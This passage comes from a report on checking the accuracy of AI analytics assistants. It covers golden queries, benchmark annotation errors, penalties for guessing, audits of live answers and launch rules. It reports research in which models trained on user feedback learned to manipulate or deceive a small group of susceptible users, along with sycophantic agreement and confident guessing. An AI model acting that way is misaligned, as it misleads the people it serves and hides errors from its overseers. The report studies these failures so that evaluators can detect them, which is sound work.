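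Even a larger effect would not have shown that users' approval makes models overconfident, because Sahoo himself added the bonus for confident words to the reward. He also measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer options, and users never see those probabilities. A model could start writing "definitely" more often without changing them. For an analytics system, it would be more relevant to measure how often it states a wrong figure without qualification.

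### When the system treats some users differently

Average results can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback such as thumbs-up from simulated users. The models reliably learned to earn good feedback through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment, but his doubts about it don't extend to the general danger of training on user feedback.

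Suppose an analytics system answers 5% of its users' questions with wrong figures. After an update, the error rate is still 5% for 98% of users but 60% for the other 2%, who approve of almost any definite number. If all users ask the same number of questions, the overall error rate rises only to 6.1%, which a data team could mistake for normal variation. The team would need to break errors down by user or department to notice the problem, and a test set written by analysts might not contain the questions those users ask.

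It is unclear how likely this is in practice. Simulated users respond as the researchers design them to, and real employees may be less predictable. A system also has less opportunity to learn such distinctions if the company only edits one shared prompt than if it trains the model. The danger is greater if the system can identify the user, for example from stored memories.

### Does the agreement come from the ratings?

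*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), suggests that human preferences are only one source of sycophancy, and perhaps not the largest. The researchers distinguish justified agreement from inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that should be corrected or qualified. A language model graded the answers, and on 299 examples its grades matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

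They first examined three collections of real people's preferences between answers, without training a model on them. For each collection, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable:

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
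| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 points | +7.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

HH-RLHF contains choices made by crowdworkers, and Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. This fits with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not reward extra sycophancy. Chatbot Arena is the most worrying of the three for analytics, because its users vote on answers to their own questions. Their large preference for answers that endorse invalid moral claims is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own questions. But the collections differ in many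 other ways, and a moral claim is very different from a disputed user count.

In the second part of the study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using scores from a language model that followed written grading instructions, rather than human approval. They chose 20 values likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one set of instructions that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with instructions that emphasised the values, 36.9% with those that emphasised their opposites, and 37.9% with neutral instructions. The gap between the first two had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points at the end, as expected from the covariance result if agreeable answers earned higher scores. With 20 randomly chosen values,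 the effects went in both directions.

This result matters to companies that use a language model to grade analytics answers because they have too few human ratings. When asked only for criteria to assess social harmony, Claude Opus wrote an instruction that rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A data team is unlikely to write that deliberately, but an instruction to reward "supportive" explanations could have a similar effect, so someone should read the full grading criteria before using them.

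The largest effect came without any training, when the researchers gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's message. When the profile matched the user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions separated the profile from the message, the profile still added 3.9 points.

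These were synthetic users and messages designed to provoke agreement, so the results don't estimate how often an analytics system would wrongly agree with its users. They do suggest that stored notes about a user may be a second cause of flattering answers. Suppose a system has stored the note "runs the spring campaign and believes it increased sign-ups" about a manager, who then asks how many sign-ups the campaign brought in. The system might choose the attribution method that credits the campaign with the most sign-ups, even if nobody had ever rated an answer. A data team that finds such errors can check for this by running the same questions without the stored notes before it blames the ratings.

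## How can the answers be checked, and how far can the check be trusted?

The researchers who trained models for approval could tell that correctness was lagging behind approval because they measured it separately. A company can do the same with a verified evaluation. The evaluation's score doesn't depend on what users notice, so it can expose a missing fraud filter that every user overlooked. But the score is still a proxy, and optimising for it can mislead the company in other ways.

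### Building the test

The first step is to choose questions. At OpenAI, each question covers a metric or type of analysis that the company particularly wants to get right. Anthropic uses two sets. For the first, Claude drafts the most common staff questions from existing dashboards, and people check them. For the second, Claude reads background material such as product roadmaps and drafts plausible questions about the rest of each subject area. Anthropic found little benefit in more than a few dozen questions per topic.

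The wording of the questions matters too. *Building a better data agent benchmark*, by the analytics entrepreneur Benn Stancil, describes an open-source test for AI agents that work with realistic company databases. How his team worded a problem often mattered more than the type of problem. Agents solved very hard problems when given a lot of direction, and sometimes struggled with simple ones when the instructions were vague. A test should therefore include questions as hurried staff would type them, such as "active users last wk?", as well as an analyst's careful versions.

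Next, an expert writes a golden query for each question. OpenAI's staff write theirs by hand. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) gives a checklist for reviewing such queries. A reviewer should check that the query returns all the required columns and no others, handles ties, duplicates and missing values correctly, and combines the right tables in the right way. In a count of active users, for example, the reviewer would check that someone who logged in on three days counts once. The checklist doesn't cover fraud, so the reviewer also has to know the company's definition of an active user.

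The correct answer to a question about "last week" changes every Monday. Anthropic deals with this by fixing the date, using a table whose contents don't change, or grading the query instead of the number. The data must also be able to expose mistakes. If the test week contained no fraudulent accounts, for example, a query without the fraud filter would pass. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) checked 100 questions from BIRD, a public collection of data questions with reference queries, and corrected the faulty ones. For six questions, they had to change the database because wrong queries could otherwise have returned the right result.

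The team can now run the system and compare its answers with the references. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI sends each question to the part of its system that writes queries, runs the resulting query, and compares the output with that of the golden query. Two differently written queries can both be right, and an extra column may do no harm, so OpenAI compares the queries as well as their results and passes both comparisons to an automatic grader, which returns a score and an explanation. If the system answers 70,000 and the golden query gives 65,000, the explanation might be that the system's query lacks the fraud filter. Comparing the queries can also reveal when the system got the right number by luck from the wrong table.

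Finally, Anthropic saves every run in a database table, along with the version of the instructions and code, the model, the checks that passed, and the time taken. Anyone can then look up whether a change helped and spot a slow decline that no single run would reveal. Stancil adds that the logs of an agent's work were as useful as its test results, because they showed what assumptions it had made.

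### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's system never scored above 21% on the company's tests without the written instructions in its skill files. With them, it consistently scores above 95% overall and around 99% in some subject areas. Most of its accuracy therefore depends on knowledge of the company's tables and definitions. Stancil similarly says that public benchmarks cannot show how well a system will do once it has a particular company's documents.

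The instructions need constant maintenance. When Anthropic's score fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month, the company moved the instructions into the same code repository as the definitions of its tables. Around 90% of its changes to the data model now include a change to the instructions. The company originally required a test score of around 90% before launching the system in a subject area, but it now writes that the score should be close to 100%.

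Anthropic also uses the test to decide how to build the system. It changes one component at a time and compares the scores, which takes about an hour per run:

| Change | Effect on the test score |
|---|---|
| Let the system search thousands of earlier queries | Less than 1 point in either direction |
| Have Claude challenge each draft answer | +6%, with 72% longer waits and 32% more tokens |
| Use a cheaper model for that review | Most of the gain lost, with no real increase in speed |
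| Keep refining the documents | Three consecutive rounds made the system worse |

The first result surprised the data team. The system had read the earlier queries before every answer, and they contained the answers to about 80% of the questions it got wrong. But having the answer available made no difference to whether the system now got the question right. The team concluded that it needed to organise its knowledge better rather than provide more of it. Satisfaction ratings could hardly have shown this, because users can't see which documents the system has read.

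These are Anthropic's own figures for a system built on a model it sells. The company doesn't give the total number of questions or margins of error, or say whether the 6% means percentage points. Stancil warns that internal benchmarks are harder to trust, especially when the company that runs them also sells an agent.

### Plain accuracy also rewards guessing

A bad version that got higher ratings can also score higher on a verified evaluation. In the earlier example with 70 easy and 30 hard questions, version A qualified its answers to the hard ones, while version B guessed and got 20 wrong. If a right answer gets one point and a qualified or wrong answer gets none, version A scores 70 and version B scores 80.

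Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this is a general problem. Under such scoring, a system never benefits from saying "I don't know", because that earns no points and a guess might. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

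The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a qualified answer 0 and a wrong answer −3. Version A still scores 70, but version B now scores 80 − 60 = 20. If a guess has a chance p of being right, its average score is:

```
p·1 + (1 − p)·(−3)  =  4p − 3
```

This is above zero, the score for a qualified answer, only if p is greater than 75%. For any penalty c, the corresponding threshold t is:

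```
t = c / (1 + c),   or equivalently   c = t / (1 − t)
```

The second form is the one that Kalai and colleagues propose. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) The choice of penalty affects the two versions as follows:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | A guess pays above | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | 70 | 20 |
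| 9 | 90% | 70 | −100 |

Version A wins with any penalty above 0.5, because only a third of version B's guesses are right. The team therefore doesn't need to find the exact penalty to avoid choosing version B. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to base the penalty on real harm, which varies with the application and its users. A company that tests one system for its own staff can at least estimate that harm. It might decide that a wrong figure cancels out nine right ones in a budget, but only one in a brainstorming session.

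Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, so that the system can adjust how cautiously it answers. The team can then run the test with several thresholds and check whether the system makes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

Penalising wrong answers may not be enough, because language models are poor at marking their own guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in general, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging was a weak guide to whether an answer was right. Models attempted 471 answers to questions that left out necessary information, and only 27 of those answers stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing. The study measured how models hedge without being asked to, so a stated threshold might help. Penalising wrong answers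 at least makes the problem visible in the score.

### Too many qualifications

Penalties create an incentive to avoid answering. A version that replied to all 100 questions with "which definition do you mean?" would score 0, well below version A. But a version D that answered 30 of the easy questions correctly and asked for a definition on the rest would score 30 and beat version B. Staff would soon stop using version D because it would ask about 40 metrics that the company has already defined.

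To prevent this, the team can label the questions for which the company has a settled definition and reliable data, then require the system to answer, say, 95% of these without qualification. Version A answers all 70 this way, but version D answers only 43% and fails. Alternatively, the team could deduct a point for each needless qualification, which would reduce version D's score to −10. Unlike the 95% requirement, however, this would make guessing more attractive on those questions. A guess would score better than a needless qualification whenever 4p − 3 is greater than −1, which lowers the threshold for p from 75% to 50%.

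A cautious system can easily withhold too many correct answers. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026), who work for the company Numberz.ai, examined a confidence score used in a commercial analytics system to decide whether to show an answer, add a warning or withhold it. The original rule withheld 35.7% of correct answers to BIRD questions and 49.0% on Spider, an older public collection. One reason was that a single unsupported claim could block an answer, even if the claim appeared only in the commentary around the figure.

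The revised rule has the system answer each question five times and show the answer without a warning only if at least four results agree and no other check fails. On Spider, this reduced the share of correct answers withheld to 8.8%. Answers shown without a warning were only modestly more accurate than answers overall, at 95.7% compared with 92.6%.

Agreement between attempts also can't reveal a mistake that the system makes every time. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example in which someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The query counts rows that name the state in the location column and returns 2. The true answer is 213, but the query misses most of the sites because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. All five attempts could make this error, just as all five could omit the fraud filter. An expert who knows the history of the table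 has to put the correct answer into the test.

### When the golden query is wrong

Experts also make mistakes, and recent audits of public collections found far more wrong or unclear reference answers than one might expect. Jin and Zhu audited part of BIRD and part of Spider 2.0, a newer collection with more complex queries. They used an AI agent to find suspicious cases and had SQL experts make the final decisions. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked a random sample of BIRD by hand. A third team, in *MCI-SQL* (2026), corrected BIRD's development set of 1,534 questions for its own use.

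| Audit | Questions | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 from BIRD | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 from Spider 2.0 | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 from BIRD | 34% |
| *MCI-SQL* | 1,534 from BIRD | 27% (412 corrected) |

The shares differ partly because the audits define errors differently. For instance, Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions as errors. Their figure for Spider 2.0 is for the August 2025 version, which the maintainers have since revised.

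Revising a benchmark doesn't necessarily remove its errors. In September 2023, the BIRD-bench website reported that the project's maintainers had checked every question in the development set and fixed all the errors they found. These fixes alone raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15%. The maintainers released another corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found.

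Many of these mistakes could just as easily occur in a company. In four Spider 2.0 questions, the reference query treated the last day of a period as midnight at the start of that day, so it left out nearly everything that happened on it. The active-user query near the start of this report would have the same fault if `login_date` stored times as well as dates, and would miss almost all of Sunday's logins. In five BIRD questions about schools, the reference query failed to exclude school districts. The documentation labelled the column that distinguishes schools from districts "unuseful". More than half of the faulty questions in both collections involved a poor understanding of the data or of how the tables were organised.

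Such errors can change which system looks best. Jin and Zhu retested 16 systems on 100 BIRD questions after correcting 48 of them, and the systems moved an average of five places in the ranking. One rose from seventh to joint first, and the original winner fell to seventh. The sample is small, and the researchers had rewritten some of the questions as well as the reference queries. But a simulation by Zhou and colleagues also led them to conclude that BIRD's errors make it impossible to reliably tell the top system from the next 20.

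A wrong reference query biases the test toward systems that make the same mistake. If the reference query omits the fraud filter, a system that also omits it passes and a system that applies it fails. A team that then tunes its system to the test will teach it the mistake. Jin and Zhu found two BIRD questions that a system had passed only because it counted duplicates just as the wrong reference query did.

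Nobody appears to have published an error rate for a company's own golden queries. It may be lower than in the public collections, since the company's experts know their own tables. But the two doctoral students who checked BIRD for Zhou and colleagues initially agreed on only 86% of the questions. For the most important metrics, a company would be sensible to have two experts write the query independently and compare the results.

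For the rest of the test, language models can help decide which golden queries to recheck. Zhou and colleagues had four models answer each BIRD question and flagged the golden query whenever most of them disagreed with it. In the random sample, this vote caught 88% of the wrong golden queries, and 71% of those it flagged were wrong. Their full system, which learns which model to trust for which kind of query, did somewhat better, but it was less reliable when two tables contradicted each other, because all the models were using the same flawed data.

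Passed questions need rechecking as well as failed ones, because rechecking only the failures can inflate a system's score. After Jin and Zhu's corrections, systems passed an average of 16.4 questions they had previously failed, but also failed 8.0 they had previously passed. A team that rechecked only the failures would have missed the second group, and the average score would have risen by about 16 points instead of about 8.

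### Questions with more than one right answer

Sometimes the reference is a reasonable answer but not the only one. One BIRD question asks which active district has the highest average reading score. The reference query uses the average recorded for a single school, but "average score" could also mean the average across all the schools in a district. Jin and Zhu found ambiguity in 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD questions. On such a question, a system can pass by happening to choose the same interpretation as the reference query, but it fails if it asks what the user means.

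Making the question more precise solves the grading problem but makes the test less realistic. Jin and Zhu rewrote a question about the slowest driver in the French Grand Prix to specify that it covered every year of the race and that the answer should be the driver's ID number. Few real users would be so thorough. If a team did this to all its questions, it would never find out how its system handles vague questions.

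*NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends accepting several reference queries for each question. This is fairer, but if both 65,000 and 70,000 count as correct, a system can pass by giving either number without explanation, even though that would mislead a user who had the other definition in mind. The test could therefore require an answer to state its definition, as in "70,000, including fraudulent accounts".

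The three-way scoring also needs adjusting for these questions, because a good qualified answer may be the best reply available and deserves more than zero. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every reply. Their framework also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user didn't write. Their example is a user who asks about phones but means landlines, and "active users" is ambiguous in much the same way. An expert could mark such questions as ambiguous in advance and give a full point to any reply that points this out.

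Other questions have no exact answer, such as Stancil's example "Which marketing campaign performed the best?", which is common and vague. His team turns some of these questions into multiple choice. In one task, the agent reads an analysis of whether racing drivers have become faster and selects the valid criticisms from a list of six. He argues that a test doesn't have to resemble real work as long as better agents score higher, which he believes they do. The multiple-choice score is therefore another proxy, and it doesn't show whether the system would raise the same criticisms without the list.

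### Missing topics and old definitions

Anthropic points out that a perfect score means only that there are no obvious gaps in the topics the test covers, and that the system could still give a wrong answer.

The company adds to its test whenever a user corrects the system. These corrections are a good source of realistic questions, but they leave out errors that users don't notice. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, users noticed only 20 of the 100 errors, so at most 20 could become test questions this way. The 80 silent errors would be missing from the test, as they are from the ratings. Questions based on dashboards have a different bias, because they cover metrics that someone has already defined and checked.

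Teams can deliberately look for harder questions. Stancil found that agents struggled most with problems they could solve only by inspecting the data, such as impossibly high values or two tables that place the same customer in different states. He suggests planting such faults in a copy of the data and telling the agent only that something has gone wrong.

A fixed date keeps the numbers from changing, but the definitions can still change. Suppose the company decides in November that trial accounts no longer count as active users. If nobody updates the golden query, a system that uses the new definition will fail the test, and one that uses the old definition will pass. Anthropic automatically reruns tests when the code they depend on changes, but that wouldn't help with a decision made in a meeting and never entered into the code. Every golden query therefore also needs an owner who reviews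 it from time to time.

### AI graders

Exact comparison of results is too rigid for a system that chooses how to present its answers. Venkat and Anjali found that BIRD's rule, which requires identical results, accepted only 54.2% of their system's answers. It rejected customer names where the reference listed ID numbers, and 0.83 where the reference said 83%. It also marked answers against reference queries that were wrong. They therefore asked a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge each answer using the question, both queries, both results and the written reply.

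An AI grader can also be wrong, and it may share blind spots with the system it grades. In this study, GPT-5.4 graded answers from GPT-5.1, a model from the same company. The researchers also asked GPT-5.1 how likely its own answers were to be right. Combining these estimates with the agreement between repeated answers predicted correctness better than agreement alone, but the improvement was smaller when exact matching rather than GPT-5.4 determined correctness. This may be because related models accept the same mistakes, or because exact matching is a crude measure. Two people checked ten of the Spider answers and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them, which is encouraging, but ten answers are far too few to establish whether its grades can be trusted.

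Kalai and colleagues warn that AI graders may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. If the grader reads the whole reply, a confident explanation could influence the grader much as it influences a user. A team can reduce this risk by having the grader compare the queries and results before it sees the explanation. Experts should also recheck some of the answers it graded, including some that it passed.

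### Tuning to the test

A team that uses a test often enough will start to optimise for it. At Anthropic, a single user correction can lead to both a change in the instructions and a new test question. The system is then tested on a question whose answer has just been added to its instructions. This is a good way to check that an old mistake hasn't returned, but passing is very weak evidence that the system avoids mistakes nobody has corrected yet.

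Repeated comparisons have a similar effect. Anthropic uses the same set of questions for every decision about the structure of its instructions. If a team tries dozens of changes and keeps the ones that score best, some will have won by luck or because they suit those questions. Mitra and Mahmud tested a prompt optimiser whose gains shrank on questions it had not used.

Anthropic advises teams to track how well the test predicts accuracy in real use. That would be a good safeguard if they could measure real accuracy independently. But one signal Anthropic monitors is how often users correct the system, which misses silent errors. If the system got better at the test questions while making more silent errors elsewhere, both the test score and the correction rate could look excellent.

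A company can check whether its instructions fit the familiar questions too closely by keeping other questions secret from the people who edit the instructions and from any software that searches for better prompts. If the system scores 97% on the familiar questions and 85% on equally difficult secret ones, the fit is probably too close, and 85% is the better estimate of how the system will do on new questions. The secret questions stop giving a reliable estimate if the team keeps using them to choose between versions or studies the failures to write new instructions. The team then has to move them to the familiar set and have experts write new ones.

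## How should ratings and checked results be combined when deciding on a change?

Secret test questions show how well a system handles questions that experts chose. A data team also has to check some of the answers that staff received in daily use to find out how often the system is right there and how reliably a thumbs-up indicates a correct answer. The team can then decide how much ratings should influence the next change.

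### Auditing live answers

Suppose an analytics system gave 10,000 answers last quarter. Users gave 550 a thumbs-up and 50 a thumbs-down, and left 9,400 unrated. Experts check a random 100 of the thumbs-up answers, a random 100 of the unrated answers, and all 50 thumbs-down answers. They don't see the ratings, because knowing that a user complained could make them look harder for a mistake. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity every answer is either right or wrong.

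| Rating | Answers | Checked | Correct | Estimated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 550 | 100 | 80% | 110 |
| None | 9,400 | 100 | 82% | 1,692 |
| Thumbs-down | 50 | 50 | 60% | 20 |

The approval rate is 550 out of 600, or 91.7%. Estimating accuracy takes more care. Experts found 192 of the 250 checked answers correct, which is 76.8%, but this average is too low. A fifth of the checks went to thumbs-down answers, which make up only 0.5% of the total. The team therefore has to weight each group by its share of all answers:

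```
0.055 × 80%  +  0.94 × 82%  +  0.005 × 60%  =  81.8%
```

Approval is about ten points higher than accuracy. About 110 wrong answers have a thumbs-up, so if the team saved every thumbs-up answer as an example for the system to imitate, a fifth of the examples would be wrong. A thumbs-down is more informative, because 40% of thumbs-down answers are wrong, compared with 18% of unrated ones. But only 20 wrong answers, about 1% of all errors, have a thumbs-down.

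The estimate of 81.8% is uncertain because the experts checked only a sample. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is:

```
standard error  =  √( sum over groups of  share² × p × (1 − p) / n )
```

Here p is the share of correct answers in a group and n is the number checked. The thumbs-down group adds no sampling error, because the experts checked all of it. The standard error is 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 89%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unrated group, where 100 checks represent 9,400 answers. The comparison between groups is even less certain, since answers with a thumbs-up could be anywhere from 12 points less accurate than unrated ones to 8 points more accurate.

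If the team had divided the 250 checks in proportion to the size of each group, it would have checked 235 unrated answers, 14 with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down. The standard error would have fallen to 2.4 points, but the team would have learned very little about the ratings from 15 rated answers. The best division depends on whether the team mainly wants to know the system's accuracy or what the ratings mean.

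Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such choices by replaying human judgements from public collections as if an evaluator were buying them one at a time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average like the one above. Unequal sampling sometimes worked better, but it could increase the error when automatic scores indicated little uncertainty and human verdicts still varied. An analytics team could have this problem if an AI grader passed nearly all the unrated answers and the team therefore checked hardly any of them.

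### The link to prediction-powered inference

The audit is a simple case of a more general method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines cheap predictions for every item with expert labels for a few, and uses the labels to measure and correct the predictions' errors. With a random sample of checked answers, the estimate of accuracy is:

```
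average prediction for all answers
  +  average of (expert verdict − prediction) for the checked answers
```

Suppose an AI grader passes 90% of all 10,000 answers. On the answers that experts also checked, its pass rate is 8 percentage points higher than theirs, so the corrected estimate is 82%.

The audit is a special case of this formula, applied to each rating group separately, in which every answer in a group gets the same prediction, say 90% for a thumbs-up. The prediction then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out and leaves only the experts' average for the group. The audit therefore requires no assumption that a thumbs-up means anything.

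More detailed predictions may not add much. Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten bins by automatic score and sampled from each. In their main comparisons, the best fixed correction within the bins then reduced the average squared error by only 1–5%. *PPI++* (2023) notes that poor predictions can even make the confidence interval worse than one based on the expert labels alone, and adds an adjustable weight to limit their influence.

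The team should also decide how many answers to check in each group before it sees any results. Liu and colleagues used a first round of labels to decide what to label next, then pooled all the labels. For 19 question-answering systems, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time.

Anthropic could also use an audit to test whether its rate of thumbs-down reactions and corrections tracks accuracy. It could check a random sample from each subject area and see whether the areas with fewer complaints also have fewer errors. Peng and Zhao don't mention such a comparison. In the invented audit, users clicked thumbs-down on 0.5% of answers when about 18% were wrong, so the rate could halve without a noticeable change in accuracy.

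### A weighted sum or a fixed limit

Once the team has both measures, it needs a rule for combining them. One option is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer from the number of approvals:

```
score  =  approvals  −  w × wrong answers
```

In the earlier two-version example, version A gave qualified answers to hard questions, and version B guessed. Out of 100 questions, version A earned 68 approvals with no wrong answers, and version B earned 76.5 with 20 wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracts w approvals from the combined score, version B scores higher when 76.5 − 20w > 68, or w < 0.425. Few people could say whether a wrong figure in a budget should subtract 0.4 or 0.5 of a thumbs-up, yet version B scores higher at 0.4 and version A scores higher at 0.5.

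Alternatively, the team can set a fixed limit on wrong answers, such as 5 per 100 questions, and choose the highest-rated version that stays within it. The team would then reject version B, however highly users rated it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using limits rather than weights when a requirement is non-negotiable. They write about training neural networks, but much of their argument also applies to choosing between versions. A weight determines how errors are traded against other goals, but doesn't set how many errors are acceptable. Lowering the weight relaxes the requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. Raising a limit from 5 wrong answers to 8 is much harder to overlook. In their example, a language model is supposed to give no unsafe answers, but its developers end up accepting a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness,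 without ever stating that they have done so.

A weighted sum also can't select some compromises. Suppose version M earns 71 approvals with 8 wrong answers. No value of w makes M the winner, because version B beats it when w is below about 0.46 and version A beats it when w is above 0.375. With a limit of 10 wrong answers, M wins. If every wrong answer does the same amount of harm, this is a fault of the limit, because either A or B is better than M. But M can be the better choice if harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example because staff stop trusting the system altogether once errors become common.

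The main advantage of a weighted sum is consistency. Kohavi and colleagues, quoted in Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?*, argue that a single metric lets an organisation settle its trade-offs once for many experiments, instead of debating them after each one. A sum also avoids the abrupt cut-off of a fixed limit. If the limit on wrong answers is 5%, a version with 5.1% loses to one with 4.9%, even if users like the first far more and the difference in errors is due to chance.

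Another weakness of a limit is that it gives no credit for having fewer errors than it allows. A version with 69 approvals and 5 wrong answers would beat version A, which has 68 approvals and no wrong answers. This matters particularly for Goodhart's law because software that searches many versions for the highest rating will tend to choose one with as many errors as the limit allows.

The team can combine the two rules by rejecting every version above the limit and then applying a penalty to the others. With a penalty of one approval per wrong answer, version A would score 68 and its rival 64. The limit protects the company if the penalty is too low, and the penalty favors versions with fewer wrong answers among those below the limit. For preferences such as shorter answers or clearer charts, a weighted sum on its own is usually enough. Ramirez and colleagues also accept penalties for soft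 preferences.

### Spotify's rule for launches

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify uses limits in A/B tests. A team chooses success metrics, which it wants to improve, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set margin. In one example, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played. Spotify also checks for significant declines in any metric and for signs that the experiment has gone wrong.

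They prefer this to a single combined metric partly because designing one takes a lot of research and agreement. Experimenters can also find a complicated formula hard to understand, and one formula may not suit every part of a large company.

In an analytics system, the approval rate could be the success metric and the wrong-answer rate the guardrail. The guardrail uses a non-inferiority test, which the new version passes only if the data make it implausible that its wrong-answer rate is higher by at least a set margin, say 3 percentage points. This is much stricter than checking for a significant increase in errors, because a small test will often find no significant increase even when errors have risen.

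Spotify can count podcast minutes automatically for every user, but an analytics team can't count wrong answers that way. It has to run both versions of the system on a verified evaluation, or have experts check live answers from each.

Requiring a version to pass several tests also raises the chance of rejecting a good one by mistake. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. Schultzberg and colleagues show that when all guardrail tests must pass, they don't need a stricter significance level, but each test needs more statistical power, meaning a higher chance of passing a good version. If two tests each have 90% power, a good version has at least an 80% chance of passing both.

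### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the current version gets 10% of questions wrong, and the team wants to rule out a rise of 3 percentage points. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that really is 3 points worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the current version. If the versions answer different questions, the number needed for each is:

```
n  =  (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03²  ≈  1,240
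```

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would require four times as many questions.

The team can save most of this work by giving both versions the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons for language models in general. A question that both versions get right, or both get wrong, doesn't contribute to the difference between them. If 6% of questions change outcome, with as many improving as getting worse, 0.06 replaces 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 in the formula:

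```
n  =  (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.06 / 0.03²  ≈  410
```

About 25 of the 410 questions would then change outcome. The two-part launch rule requires 90% power rather than 80%, so the team would need about 570 shared questions.

Miller's own example requires about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, because he assumes more variation between the models and uses a two-sided test. A team should therefore use earlier runs to estimate the share of questions whose outcome changes. It can also run the current version twice and compare the results, much as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two samples from the same model as a test where the true effect is zero. If 4% of outcomes change between those two runs, most of the 6% is random variation.

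Asking each question several times reduces that variation. In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points when each question is answered ten times instead of once. But repeated answers don't make up for a narrow choice of questions. A test with ten wordings for each of 41 metrics has 410 questions, but if the system misinterprets a metric, it may get all ten wrong. Miller calls a group of related questions a cluster. On one public reading test, taking clusters into account tripled the standard error.

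Overconfidence in test scores seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a reanalysis of a public comparison of several models, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

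With only 50 questions, a 10% wrong-answer rate has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a version that is right 90% of the time could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98%. Even in a paired comparison where 6% of questions switch between right and wrong, the smallest rise in the wrong-answer rate that the team could reliably rule out is nearly 9 points.

Anthropic's few dozen test questions per topic are consistent with the larger numbers above, because a company with 30 topics and 40 questions on each has 1,200 in total. Decisions about a single topic are harder because they use only 40 questions. A system whose true accuracy is 85% would reach Anthropic's original launch threshold of 90% on about one in four such tests.

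### Can an AI grader replace some of the experts?

AI graders can check thousands of live answers, so a team might hope to need fewer expert checks. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a way to test whether a system's failure rate is below a fixed limit, using a few expert labels and many labels from an imperfect grader. The experts' labels show how often the grader flags wrong answers and how often it flags correct ones by mistake. The test then converts the limit on wrong answers into a limit on flagged answers:

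```
limit on flags  =  limit × (share of wrong answers flagged)
                   +  (1 − limit) × (share of correct answers flagged)
```

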